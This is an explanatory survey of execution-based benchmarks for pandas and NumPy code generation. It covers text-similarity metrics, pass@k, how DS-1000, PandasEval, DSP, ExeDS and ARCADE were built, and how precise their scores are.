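# Execution-based benchmarks for data analysis in pandas and NumPy: how they are built and what their scores show

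## Data analysis in code, and why answers are graded by running them

pandas and NumPy are free libraries for the programming language Python. Analysts use them to load data, correct and rearrange it, and compute answers from it, in short programs that do much of the work of a spreadsheet. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, can write many of these programs from a request in plain English. An execution-based benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well they do it. Researchers give a model each task, run the code that it writes, and judge the result.

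Several such benchmarks for pandas and NumPy appeared in 2022, including ARCADE, DSP, ExeDS, DS-1000, PandasEval and NumpyEval. Until shortly before then, researchers mostly scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a human-written program, without running the code.

### Tables, notebooks and requests

The central object in pandas is the DataFrame, a table whose rows and columns carry labels. Here is a small one, `df`, with invented data about four video games:

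| | game | year | hours | rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anvil | 2020 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1 | Birch | 2021 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Comet | 2021 | NaN | 4.2 |
| 3 | Delta | 2022 | 16 | 4.1 |

The numbers down the left side are row labels, which together form the index. NaN ("not a number") marks a missing value. Each column, with its index, is a Series, and pandas' *Intro to data structures* compares the whole DataFrame to a spreadsheet or a dictionary of Series. The DataFrame is built on the NumPy array, which NumPy's *the absolute basics for beginners* describes as homogeneous and N-dimensional, meaning a grid of values of one type with any number of dimensions. An array has no row labels, so NumPy adds two arrays position by position, whereas pandas adds two Series by matching their labels and writes NaN wherever a label occurs in only one of them.

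Most tasks in these benchmarks are either data wrangling or exploratory data analysis (EDA). Data wrangling means cleaning and reshaping data to prepare it for analysis, for instance by filling in the missing hours for Comet. EDA means querying and summarising data to learn what is in it before any formal modelling, for instance by finding which year has the highest average rating.

Analysts often do both in a notebook, a document that mixes text, code and results. They can run each code cell separately and look at its output before deciding what to write next. The request that a model must turn into code for the next cell is called the intent. *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ARCADE, gives an example that uses a table of games. An early intent is to add the minimum and maximum playing hours as two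 new columns. Four cells later, another is to find the average maximum completion time of the Fallout games added in 2021. A reader or model can understand the second request only after seeing that the earlier cell created a column called `max`.

Even a request that leaves no doubt about the answer leaves the code wide open. Suppose that the intent is "What is the average rating of the games from 2021?" Each of these lines gives 4.0:

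```python
df[df["year"] == 2021]["rating"].mean()
df.groupby("year")["rating"].mean().loc[2021]
np.mean(df["rating"].to_numpy()[df["year"].to_numpy() == 2021])
```

The first line filters the table and then averages, the second averages every year and then selects one, and the third switches from pandas to NumPy partway through. An analyst could also write a loop, or spread the steps over five lines with her own variable names. But changing a single digit in the first line, from 2021 to 2020, gives the wrong answer, 4.5. Errors can also be hard to spot. `df["hours"].mean()` returns 17.0 because pandas skips the missing value by default, but `df["hours"].to_numpy().mean()` returns NaN.

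### Scoring code by its text

The strictest way to score code by its text is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference solution, the benchmark's own code for the task. BLEU gives partial credit. Researchers introduced it in 2002 for machine translation, to avoid paying people to read every output. It measures the share of short word sequences in the candidate that also occur in the reference, and penalizes candidates that are too short. Papers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) lists thirteen code-generation projects from 2016 to 2022, ten of which reported BLEU.

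Agashe, Iyer and Zettlemoyer (2019) brought this practice to notebooks in *JuICe*. They collected about 659,000 public notebooks from GitHub for training, and drew some 3,700 development and test examples from university assignments and class exercises. Given the text and code above a cell, a model had to write the cell. Their best model, an older type of neural network than today's language models, scored 20.9 BLEU and 5.7% exact match on the test set.

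In the same paper, Agashe and colleagues estimated human performance by scoring students' own solutions to some of the test problems, which got about 60 BLEU and 23% exact match. The students probably lost most of the other 40 BLEU points because they wrote their code differently from the reference. Agashe and colleagues also checked 50 of the model's "errors" by hand and found that 15% were equivalent to the reference but worded differently. They suggested running the code instead, but this was hard to do with JuICe because it did not include the data files that the notebooks load.

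One response was to build a better text metric. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combined four scores:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha B + \beta B_w + \gamma S + \delta D$$

Here *B* is ordinary BLEU, and *B<sub>w</sub>* is BLEU with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. *S* compares the two programs' syntax trees, ignoring names, and *D* compares their data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which. Each term has a weight of a quarter in the worked examples.

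Ren and colleagues motivate the fourth term with a function that should compute the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable. It still gets a BLEU of 95.47, and its syntax tree matches the reference's perfectly. In a second example, a correct program loses points only because it names a local variable differently from the reference. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for this case, but in both, BLEU is below 76 and CodeBLEU is higher but still below 89, while Ren and colleagues say a human expert would give the program 100. They object to running the programs instead because execution needs separate arrangements for each programming language and compiler, as well as computing resources.

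### The evidence against text scores

The clearest evidence for data analysis comes from ExeDS, a benchmark of 534 notebook problems that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, built on JuICe after recovering the missing data files. They scored the same answers both ways, by text and by whether the code's output matched the expected output. These are some of their results, all in per cent or on a scale of 0 to 100:

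| Model | Correct output | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuPyT5 | 31.6 | 35.3 | 6.2 | 41.1 |
| Codex | 27.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| PyMT5 | 19.7 | 25.7 | 2.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-neo-2.7B | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 28.8 |
| CodeGPT | 12.7 | 26.4 | 1.5 | 28.6 |

Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, produced more than twice as many correct outputs as CodeGPT but had nearly the lowest BLEU score in the study, so a researcher choosing between the two by BLEU would have picked CodeGPT.

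Huang and colleagues gave every model except Codex further training on over 100,000 cells from the JuICe notebooks, so part of the BLEU gap may reflect a notebook style that Codex had no chance to learn. But GPT-neo-2.7B and CodeGPT both had the extra training, and they got almost the same share of outputs right even though their BLEU scores were 9.1 and 26.4. Text scores do carry some information, since JuPyT5, a Microsoft model trained on notebooks, comes first in every column. They still cannot be trusted to rank two models, which is what people used them for.

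The second piece of evidence comes from DSP, a benchmark of 1,119 problems from student notebooks with the instructors' tests attached. In *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant*, Chandel, Clement and colleagues (2022) had the model JuPyT5 write 100 answers to each problem, then compared the share that passed with the answers' average CodeBLEU score. They saw "only perhaps a weak correlation". This compares easy problems with hard ones, so by itself it does not show whether CodeBLEU can separate right answers from wrong ones to the same problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, made that comparison using BLEU on HumanEval, a set of 164 general Python problems. Within a problem, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right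 ones.

Other studies also find that text metrics judge code poorly, though they differ on how poorly. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports correlations between 0.11 and 0.50 for BLEU and CodeBLEU against passing the HumanEval tests, across four programming languages. Evtikhiev and colleagues compared metrics with developers' ratings instead of tests. They studied one-line Python answers to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. When two models' scores differed by less than five points, none of six text metrics could be used to predict reliably which model the developers would prefer. Papers had been claiming progress based on smaller differences.

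Some studies still grade code with text-similarity scores. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) cite work from 2025 that judged translated code this way, and they measured correlations from -0.13 to 0.35 between such scores and whether the translated program behaved correctly. Their task was turning machine code back into a higher-level form, which is very different from writing pandas code. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) is more typical now. It treats passing tests as the measure of correctness and keeps CodeBLEU as a secondary measure of code similarity. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) calls BLEU's validity for code "debatable" and advises researchers against justifying a metric merely by its use in earlier papers.

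Running the code measures the right thing, but it is difficult in practice. Somebody has to supply the data, the right library versions and an isolated environment, since nobody knows in advance what a generated program will do. pandas 3.0 changed the default type of text columns, so the same code can now produce a table with different column types. Somebody also has to decide what counts as the right result. Evtikhiev and colleagues argued in 2022 that tests would not fully replace text metrics for the time being, because each setting needs its own carefully made dataset. Huang and colleagues point out that a notebook cell prints its output for a human reader, with captions and formatting, so a plain comparison of outputs rejects some correct answers.

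### One attempt or a hundred

A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the same intent can give a right program on one try and a wrong one on the next. The standard way to report this is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is graded right. The obvious method is to draw *k* answers and look, but the result jumps about from one run to another. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n* of samples for each task (200, in their case), count the number *c* that pass, and compute

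$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from the *n*, and the numerator is the number of those choices in which every answer is wrong. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the chance that *k* randomly chosen answers include at least one right answer. The benchmark's score is the average of this chance over all tasks.

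If 2 of 5 samples are correct, pass@1 is 2/5 = 0.4. The five samples form 10 possible pairs, and in 3 of them both samples are wrong, so pass@2 is 1 - 3/10 = 0.7. Estimating pass@2 from pass@1 as 1 - 0.6 × 0.6 would give 0.64 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives values that are too low on average.

The choice of *k* can change the impression that a model makes. On DSP, JuPyT5's best version scored 33.4% at pass@1 and 77.5% at pass@100. The abstract leads with the second number. Chandel and colleagues do call it "a most optimistic metric" in their discussion, since a real user may not put up with 100 candidate answers. (The first number may be slightly pessimistic. They sampled with a high degree of randomness, which Chen and colleagues found to help pass@100 and hurt pass@1.)

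With several candidates, somebody also has to pick the right one. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k describes the best of *k* samples as chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) states the general rule that any real method of choosing succeeds at most as often as pass@k, and matches it only with perfect checking. So pass@100 describes the success rate of a user who can recognise a right answer among 100 samples, perhaps because she has written test cases beforehand, while pass@1 describes that of a user who can't and has to accept a single sample.

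These two users can get very different results. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples and the oracle. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar spread for a small model on school mathematics problems, with 32 samples per question. Accuracy was 21% for a single sample, 46% for a majority vote among the answers, and 77% with a perfect checker. A checker that tested only whether the answer was properly formatted did no better than picking at random.

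That last result is worrying for data analysis, if it carries over. An analyst who asks for an average usually doesn't know it already. She will notice a crash or a rating of 400, but she may miss a plausible wrong number in a tidy table. Pass@1 is therefore the relevant figure for most everyday use. Running the same kind of request unattended every week calls for a stricter measure, such as pass^k, which the software-engineering guidelines describe as the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. With the five samples above, a random pair has a 7 in 10 chance of containing at least one right answer and a 1 in 10 chance of containing two.

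## Benchmarks built from Stack Overflow questions

Stack Overflow is a convenient source of tasks because programmers post problems they are stuck on and vote on one another's answers. A typical pandas post contains a request in the asker's own words, a small example table, the desired result, and an answer the asker has marked as accepted. It rarely contains a complete, runnable program or a rule for judging answers that differ from the accepted one. Both were added by hand for PandasEval, NumpyEval and DS-1000.

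### PandasEval and NumpyEval

In *CERT*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) made PandasEval and NumpyEval to test a training method of the same name. The method relies on the fact that programs using the same library tend to share a skeleton. For example, one program loads a file of tweets, counts the labels and looks at a random tweet, and another does the same with conference papers and their titles. Without the names and other details, both programs have the same three lines, and the line that does the counting is `variable[string].value_counts(normalize=bool)`.

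CERT uses two models, both further trained on files that use the library. The first, the sketcher, generates 200 code skeletons from the request, and CERT keeps the most common one. The second, the generator, uses the request and that skeleton to fill in the details. In the version that worked best, the skeleton hides only constants, such as strings and numbers, and keeps the variable names.

To build the benchmarks, Zan and colleagues searched Stack Overflow for posts tagged pandas or NumPy that had many votes and an accepted answer. They rewrote each post by hand as a short piece of code with a comment and a gap to fill, staying close to the post's wording but fixing unclear descriptions and faulty code. Two programmers with over three years' experience of the library then checked the quality of the problems by attempting them as a model would. This produced 101 problems for each library.

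In one NumpyEval problem, an array `x` holds the values 1, 2 and 3 in three rows and one column. The task, given in a comment, is to flatten `x` to one dimension. The reference solution is `out = x.reshape(3,)`. The grader runs the model's code and compares the final value of `out` with the expected array. This variable check amounts to a single test case (an input with a condition that the code's result must meet).

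Other problems ask for a function, such as one that rescales every column of a table except the last. Because a function can be run on many inputs, Zan and colleagues wrote 20 test cases for each of these problems, and an answer has to pass all 20. These problems make up 64% of PandasEval but only 30% of NumpyEval, so the grade on the other 70% of NumpyEval problems depends on one value.

The main results are for PyCodeGPT, a small model the team had trained on Python files. The middle row is a control in which the model got extra training on the same library files but without skeletons.

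| Model (2022) | PandasEval pass@1 | PandasEval pass@100 | NumpyEval pass@1 | NumpyEval pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCodeGPT | 12.75% | 59.65% | 18.04% | 63.37% |
| With more library code | 19.80% | 60.04% | 20.50% | 56.06% |
| With CERT | 28.42% | 60.96% | 31.47% | 66.41% |

The abstract of *CERT* reports a 15.67-point improvement on PandasEval. About 7 of those points came from training on more pandas code, and the skeletons added nearly 9. Pass@100 hardly moved, so CERT mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve once in a hundred tries. The scores for every model in the table are somewhat inflated, because Zan and colleagues tried ten sampling temperatures and reported the best result.

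The problems came from Stack Overflow rather than GitHub partly so that they would be new to the models. This was reasonable for small models trained on Python files, but much less so for later models trained on the web in general, including Stack Overflow.

*Jigsaw* (Jain, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2021) had already used the names "PandasEval1" and "PandasEval2" for two different sets of tasks. Jigsaw is a tool that repairs pandas code written by a language model. PandasEval1 has 68 one-line tasks that the researchers wrote after reading forums such as Stack Overflow. For PandasEval2, they gave 25 people at a hackathon 21 tasks, each shown as pictures of a table before and after a change. The participants described each task in their own words, producing 725 different requests.

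Some of the requests were imprecise. In one picture, "France" becomes "FR" in the country column but stays unchanged in another, but one participant asked to replace it in every cell. Jain and colleagues discarded requests that were clearly wrong and kept the vaguer ones. They counted an answer as correct if it reproduced the example tables and looked right to a human reader.

With some worked examples in its prompt, Codex scored 52.0% on the researchers' tasks and 31.2% on the hackathon requests. Automatically trying other variable names in its code raised the hackathon score to 67.5%. Evidently people often don't say which table they mean or what to call the result. PandasEval, NumpyEval and DS-1000 mostly avoid this problem because the surrounding code already contains the names.

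### How DS-1000 was made

Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) built a larger benchmark, *DS-1000*. Five of them spent about 1,200 hours turning 451 Stack Overflow posts into 1,000 problems. Of these, 291 use pandas and 220 use NumPy. The rest use five other Python libraries for charts, scientific computing and machine learning.

The problems in DS-1000 come from Stack Overflow posts with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. There were 26,248 such posts for pandas and 15,881 for NumPy. Older posts have had more time to collect votes, so the pandas threshold varied by year. A post from 2011 needed 50 votes and 5,000 views, while one from 2021 needed one vote and 1,000 views. The researchers then drew 1,000 posts at random for each library and scored them by hand. They favored posts that had a clear description, an example of input and output, practical value and testable answers,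 and that they expected models to find difficult. The highest-scoring posts went into the benchmark, 100 for pandas and 97 for NumPy.

Because of the difficulty criterion, a DS-1000 score does not estimate the share of ordinary pandas questions a model can answer. For 2022 models, that share was probably higher than the score.

**Runnable context.** For each post, the team wrote the import statements, built the example data, and fixed the name of the variable that should hold the answer. They also put together a reference solution from the most popular replies, and popular replies are not always right. In one post, the asker wants the names of columns that contain the word "spike" but are not exactly "spike". The reply with the most votes ignores the second condition:

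```python
[col for col in df.columns if 'spike' in col]
```

Lai and colleagues corrected the solution and strengthened the test to cover the condition. They also pinned pandas to version 1.3.5 and NumPy to version 1.21.6.

**Tests.** DS-1000 converts each post's own example into a test case and adds others written by hand. Problems have only 1.6 test cases on average, with 1.7 for pandas and 2.0 for NumPy. The paper attributes this to the inputs, which are whole tables or matrices and take more work to write than a number or a short list.

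The graders often allow for rounding when they compare outputs. A few were harder to design. One problem, for example, requires random numbers from a log-uniform distribution, so two correct programs will return different numbers. Its grader uses a statistical test to check whether the model's numbers and those from the reference solution could have come from the same distribution.

In addition, 19.4% of the problems have a surface-form constraint, a rule that the code must or must not contain a given function or keyword. This applies to 12.0% of the pandas problems and 36.4% of the NumPy problems. The rules are mainly meant to require fast code. People who ask how to do something in NumPy often already know how to write a loop and want the much faster built-in operation, so a program that loops over the rows can return the right numbers without answering the question.

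Only 451 of the 1,000 problems are close to the original posts. The team wrote the other 549 as variants so that a model could not succeed by remembering a published answer. In 152 of these, the wording or the example changes but the solution stays the same. In another 235, the solution changes but does not become harder. For example, a request to add the inverse of each column becomes a request to add its exponential. The last 162 are deliberately more difficult.

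At least three people who knew the library checked each problem. They also tested the graders with answers they knew were wrong, such as the solution to the original post in place of the solution to its variant, and tightened any grader that accepted one. They then audited the graders on a sample of Codex's answers and found few mistakes.

The finished problems average 140 words, but their reference solutions average only 3.6 lines (5.4 for pandas and 2.5 for NumPy).

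### What selection leaves out

Lai and colleagues excluded more than half of the posts they considered because the asker wanted an explanation, either of an algorithm or of something more general. They also excluded questions about hardware, software errors and exact running times, and any others that their graders could not test. PandasEval and NumpyEval have a similar bias, since each problem must end in code with a checkable result.

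An analyst may ask questions whose answers are not DataFrames, such as why two ways of computing an average disagree, or whether it makes sense to fill in missing values with zeros. DS-1000 scores therefore do not directly measure how well a model handles such questions.

Requiring an accepted answer also removes the questions that nobody on the forum managed to settle. Someone who posts on Stack Overflow has usually done part of the analysis already, by noticing that something is wrong, finding the step responsible, and cutting the data down to a few rows that show it. A model given the post does not have to do this work, though working out that a column mixes two date formats, for example, can take longer than writing the line that fixes it.

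### DS-1000 scores from 2022 to 2026

The best model in the original paper was Codex-002, a later version of Codex, which scored 43.3% at pass@1 overall, 30.1% on the pandas problems and 46.5% on the NumPy problems. For these scores, the model was given the code both before and after the gap. When it was given only the code before the gap, with the missing information moved into the text, its overall score was 39.2%.

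Differences in setup affect the scores of later models just as much. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 45.1% on DS-1000 in one set of tests from 2025 and 51.0% in *DomAgent* (2026). In *DomAgent*, its score rose to 58.6% when another model supplied it with relevant material. A six-point gap between two papers may therefore be due entirely to setup.

The newest published scores are from 20 November 2026. They come from a public leaderboard run by Ai2, a research institute that divides DS-1000 into 100 problems for development and 900 for testing. Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, reproduces the leaderboard and describes the entry at the top, which he submitted himself:

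| System | Date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-002 | 2022 | 43.3% | One attempt, no chance to run code |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general-purpose agent | November 2026 | 84.9% | Can run code before answering |
| Borthwick's best agent | November 2026 | 87.3% | Can run code; developed on 100 DS-1000 problems |

An agent is a model that runs code, reads the results and continues over many steps. Codex-002 had to write its answer without running any code, whereas the 2026 systems could test their code and fix whatever crashed. This must account for some of the rise from 43% to 87%, although nobody has measured how much. Being able to run code is not enough for a high score, since general-purpose agents with weaker models score as low as 2.7% on the same leaderboard.

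The 84.9% is the better guide to what a current model can do on these problems, because the agent behind it was not designed for DS-1000. Borthwick's agent was designed for the benchmark, by a program that writes and selects agents and used the 100 development problems as a guide. The agent has models from three companies each write a solution, runs all three, and accepts a result if the majority agree on it. If there is no majority, it brings in more models or a judge. It also rewrites loops as built-in array operations, because some of DS-1000's hidden surface-form constraints require them. This rewriting raises the benchmark score but makes little difference to an analyst who only wants the right number. The agent costs about five cents per problem, compared with about 25 cents for the Gemini agent.

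Avoiding a purely random split may have another advantage. The 1,000 problems come from 451 posts, so a random split into sets of 100 and 900 would leave variants of many development problems in the test set.

### DSCodeBench, a reply to DS-1000

Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *DSCodeBench* that DS-1000's solutions are too short to resemble real programs, that it has too few tests, and that its descriptions are badly organised. Their benchmark also has 1,000 problems, including 92 for pandas and 131 for NumPy. Its solutions average 22.5 lines, and each problem has 200 test cases by default.

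Ouyang and colleagues used Stack Overflow only as a starting point for finding code on GitHub. They searched GitHub for each line of code in DS-1000's reference solutions and in popular Stack Overflow answers, which returned 807,198 pieces of code. They turned these into standalone functions and kept those that came from projects with at least ten stars, made at least three library calls, and ran successfully on at least one generated input.

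For each surviving function, a language model wrote a script that produces random inputs. The function's outputs on those inputs are the expected results. A language model also wrote the task description from the code, and four of the researchers edited everything by hand.

The 200 tests are an improvement, but it is possible to work out a limit on how much they matter. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, GPT-4o solved 39.2% of the problems. On another 10.5%, its code passed some of the tests and failed others. A benchmark with one or two tests per problem would have accepted some of those programs, so extra tests lowered the score by at most 10.5 points and probably by less. (More tests also do nothing about an error in the GitHub function itself. Ouyang and colleagues assume that the function is correct, so a program without the error would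 fail.)

The descriptions seem to matter more. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o solved only 20.2% of the problems. The number of problems for each library and the average solution length are the same in both versions, but the average description grew from 276 words to 474, mainly because of a new section that sets out the logic of the solution step by step. GPT-4o's score on the pandas problems rose from 12.0% to 36.6%. The paper does not isolate the effect of the new section, but it is the obvious explanation. The section also weakens the claim to realism, because an analyst who can write out all the steps has already done much of the work, while a person who posts a question on Stack Overflow doesn't know the answer.

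Ouyang and colleagues also argue that DS-1000 is unreliable because larger models do not always score higher on it than smaller ones. In their tests, a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 13.6%, while the version with 6.7 billion got 17.2%. One Qwen model got 0.5% on DS-1000 and 11.6% on the supposedly harder DSCodeBench. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such results partly to models that returned nothing or did not follow DS-1000's fill-in-the-gap format. If so, the fault is largely in the required answer format, and a different prompt might fix it without changing the problems.

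### How precise the scores are

A benchmark's problems are a sample of the many that its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model answers each of *n* unrelated problems once and gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

PandasEval and NumpyEval each have 101 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/101), or about 5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about twice that in each direction, so a model that scores 50% could plausibly score anywhere from 40% to 60% on a much larger set of similar problems. Averaging over many answers to each problem, as Zan and colleagues did with 200, makes the error somewhat smaller but doesn't eliminate it, because there are still only 101 problems.

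CERT's overall gain on PandasEval, from 12.75% to 28.42%, is unlikely to be due to chance. It is nearly three times its standard error of 5.6 points, even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems. The part of the gain that came from the skeletons is less certain, because the difference between 19.80% and 28.42% is only about 1.4 standard errors by the same calculation. That calculation overstates the uncertainty, since both models answered the same problems and luck in the choice of problems affects both scores. The paper's other comparisons also give some support. Zan and colleagues tried CERT on two base models and two benchmarks, and it beat the control in all four cases, by between 4.7 and 11 points at pass@1.

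For DS-1000, the formula gives 1.6 points at a score of 50%. But it assumes that the problems are unrelated, and variants of one post are not. A model that doesn't know the relevant pandas function will probably fail on the original and on its variants as well. If each post has *m* variants, counting the original, and the results within a post have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error becomes approximately

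$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

The pandas part of DS-1000 has 291 problems from 100 posts, so *m* is about 2.9. If results on variants of the same post were uncorrelated, the standard error at a score of 50% would be 2.9 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 4.1 points. If all variants of a post succeeded or failed together, it would be 5.0 points, the same as for PandasEval with its 101 problems. The actual standard error is somewhere between 2.9 and 5.0 points, since some variants are harder than their originals by design.

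Rerunning the same test does not reveal this kind of error. Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on DS-1000 three times, and its score varied by only about 0.3 points. They treat small variation between runs as a sign that a benchmark is reliable, but all three runs used the same 1,000 problems.

The top two agents on the current leaderboard, Borthwick's agent and the Gemini agent, are 2.4 points apart. The standard error of that difference would be 1.6 points if each had been tested on a separate sample of 900 unrelated problems. Testing both on the same problems reduces the error, but some of those problems are variants of one another, which increases it. The order of the two agents is therefore uncertain. Both score over 40 points higher than Codex-002, a gap far too large to be sampling error.

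## Benchmarks built from notebooks

A notebook can hold a whole analysis that loads a real data file and builds each step on earlier ones, while a Stack Overflow post usually shows one step on a few made-up rows. GitHub has millions of public notebooks, but few are ready to use as test material. Many don't run on another person's computer, often because the data file is missing. Most also lack a clear request for each cell and a rule for judging answers that differ from the original code.

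DSP, ExeDS and ARCADE each work around these problems differently. At least some of the notebooks in each come from Agashe and colleagues' JuICe collection, so the three benchmarks are less independent of one another than they look.

### DSP: coursework with the instructor's tests

Chandel and colleagues avoided having to write tests by using coursework that already had them. Their notebooks come from courses that use nbgrader, a tool for marking assignments automatically. An nbgrader assignment has cells that explain a problem, a cell for the student's solution, and a grading cell with the instructor's tests. The tests are assert statements, which are lines of Python that stop the program with an error if a condition is false. With the small table of video games `df`, for instance, an instructor could ask for a Series called `hours_filled` in which the column's mean replaces the missing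 value, and then grade it like this:

```python
assert hours_filled.isna().sum() == 0
assert abs(hours_filled[2] - 17.0) < 0.001
```

The team ran about 33,000 nbgrader notebooks from 448 GitHub repositories in a standard installation of Python's data libraries. They discarded a notebook if a cell took more than ten minutes, a data file was missing, or it needed a library outside the installation. About 6% of the notebooks, 2,134 in all, passed. Many of these did not really test the student's work, so the team kept only problems whose assert statements mention a function, class or variable that the solution cell defines. That left 1,119 problems in 306 notebooks, with about two assert statements per problem.

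Chandel and colleagues then sorted a random sample by hand to see what they had collected:

| Kind of problem | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compute a derivative | 39.5% |
| General programming | Write a sorting algorithm | 26% |
| Data science | Group the rows of a pandas table | 20% |
| Machine learning | Build and train a model | 12.5% |
| Other | Fetch a web page | 2% |

(The paper's caption describes the sample as 50 examples, but 39.5% of 50 is not a whole number. All five shares fit a total of 200 problems exactly, and 50 notebooks would contain roughly that many, so the sample was probably 50 notebooks.)

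By this count, only a fifth of the problems in DSP ("Data Science Problems") are data science, or a third if machine learning is included. A model that solved every mathematics and programming problem and failed everything else would score about 65%. A safer reading is that a DSP score measures how well a model does Python coursework, much of it mathematics. Measuring pandas skill would require a score on the pandas problems alone, which the paper doesn't give.

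The filtering may have contributed to this mix. A missing data file was one reason for discarding a notebook, and a sorting exercise doesn't need a data file. In the finished benchmark, 395 problems (35%) are in notebooks that load data.

The pandas problems also seem to be among the easier ones. Chandel and colleagues report that the problems their model solved most often were mainly common DataFrame operations, such as dropping a column. Both hard problems they show are mathematical, and one requires a standard measure of a vector's length that is named but not defined in the assignment.

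Their model, JuPyT5, is small, with about 350 million parameters. They trained it on more than seven million different notebooks from GitHub, after removing the repositories that JuICe uses for testing. In training, the model had to write a missing cell from the cells around it. On DSP, the best version's input also includes the grading cell, which contains the tests its code must pass. All the other solution cells in the notebook contain correct code, so a mistake in one problem cannot affect later ones.

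### ExeDS: short cells with printed results

Huang and colleagues compared the printed output of the model's code with that of the original cell instead of using tests. This let them use notebooks that were not written for automatic grading. They downloaded JuICe's missing data files from the original repositories and removed notebooks that still would not run.

The next filters applied to single cells. Huang and colleagues dropped any cell that was longer than five lines, used the notebook's own custom functions, or used a variable that did not appear in the five cells before it. They also dropped cells whose output was a figure, and some of the very common cells, such as those that print a table's dimensions. They do not report how many notebooks or cells each filter removed.

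Two university students then wrote a request for each remaining cell. They could see the earlier cells, the code and its output, and had to describe what the code does and what it should print. The team discarded cells that the students found hard to describe. The result was 534 problems from 278 notebooks.

Most of these filters favour simple tasks, and the finished benchmark reflects that:

| What the code does | Share |
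|---|---|
| Compute a statistic, such as an average | 40% |
| Look up a value, such as a maximum | 19% |
| Machine learning | 16% |
| Check a property, such as a column's type | 10% |
| Simple arithmetic | 6% |
| Change the data, for instance by sorting it | 5% |
| Display some rows or columns | 4% |

ExeDS contains very little data wrangling, probably because it grades code on printed output and a cell that cleans a column usually prints nothing. The outputs are also simple, with a single number as the right answer to 55% of the problems and a DataFrame to only 11%.

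Even short cells can be difficult if they depend on earlier ones. The models in the study received the three cells before the gap and a line listing the table's column names. Huang and colleagues examined 154 of JuPyT5's answers that crashed. They found that 45% used a variable that did not exist and 22% misused the structure of the table, for example by referring to a column that wasn't there. Only 8% had a syntax error.

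### ARCADE: a series of requests about one table

Yin and colleagues at Google wanted to test models on the kind of requests an analyst might type to an assistant while working. These requests are short and come one after another about the same data. They took some of the problems from existing notebooks and had the rest written from scratch.

The benchmark changed slightly between the preprint and the conference paper:

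| | Preprint, December 2022 | Published version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| From existing notebooks | 422 problems, 63 notebooks | 417 problems, 61 notebooks |
| Written from scratch | 660 problems, 70 notebooks | 661 problems, 70 notebooks |
| Total | 1,082 problems, 133 notebooks | 1,078 problems, 131 notebooks |

The introductions of both versions give 136 notebooks, which matches neither total. The published figures of 1,078 and 131 are the ones to use.

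**Existing notebooks.** The team began with more than 1.5 million notebooks from JuICe and a public Google database. They searched for cells that made at least three pandas calls or came directly after a short question in the text. They grouped the notebooks by the dataset each one loads, chose 36 datasets, and took the notebooks with the most suitable cells, 63 in all.

Eight freelancers with an average of three years' experience fixed the code and wrote a request for each chosen cell, spending three to four minutes on each problem. Many of the notebooks were tutorials, so the freelancers also deleted background explanations and hints. The paper's first author reviewed every problem.

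**New notebooks.** The GitHub notebooks may be in models' training data. To get problems that could not be, Yin and colleagues chose 70 datasets uploaded to the data-sharing site Kaggle since February 2022. The three best freelancers wrote a notebook for each dataset, this time writing each request before its solution. They could ask whatever they found interesting, but the instructions discouraged tasks that one line of code could solve. One example in the instructions is to count the users whose credit card expires in 2024, using a table that stores the dates as text such as "08/26". These problems took 13 minutes each on average. Another freelancer checked them, and then the first author did.

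By these figures, the freelancers spent roughly 170 hours writing the problems, while DS-1000 took 1,200 hours for a similar number. Much of the difference must come from the tests, since ARCADE only compares each answer with a reference output, using fuzzy output matching that accepts some differences in form.

The team then rechecked the problems that Codex-002 failed in all 50 attempts. This takes little effort and helps find problems that are impossible because of a mistake. It may also favour Codex-002 slightly, since the team did not recheck problems that only other models failed.

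Requests average about 16 words in the existing notebooks and 18 in the new ones. The freelancers had a 35-page guide with instructions to write naturally and briefly. It also encouraged them to refer to the data indirectly, for example by asking to convert "all binary columns" without listing them. A model then has to work out from the data which columns qualify. About half of the requests are underspecified, meaning that several outputs would reasonably satisfy them.

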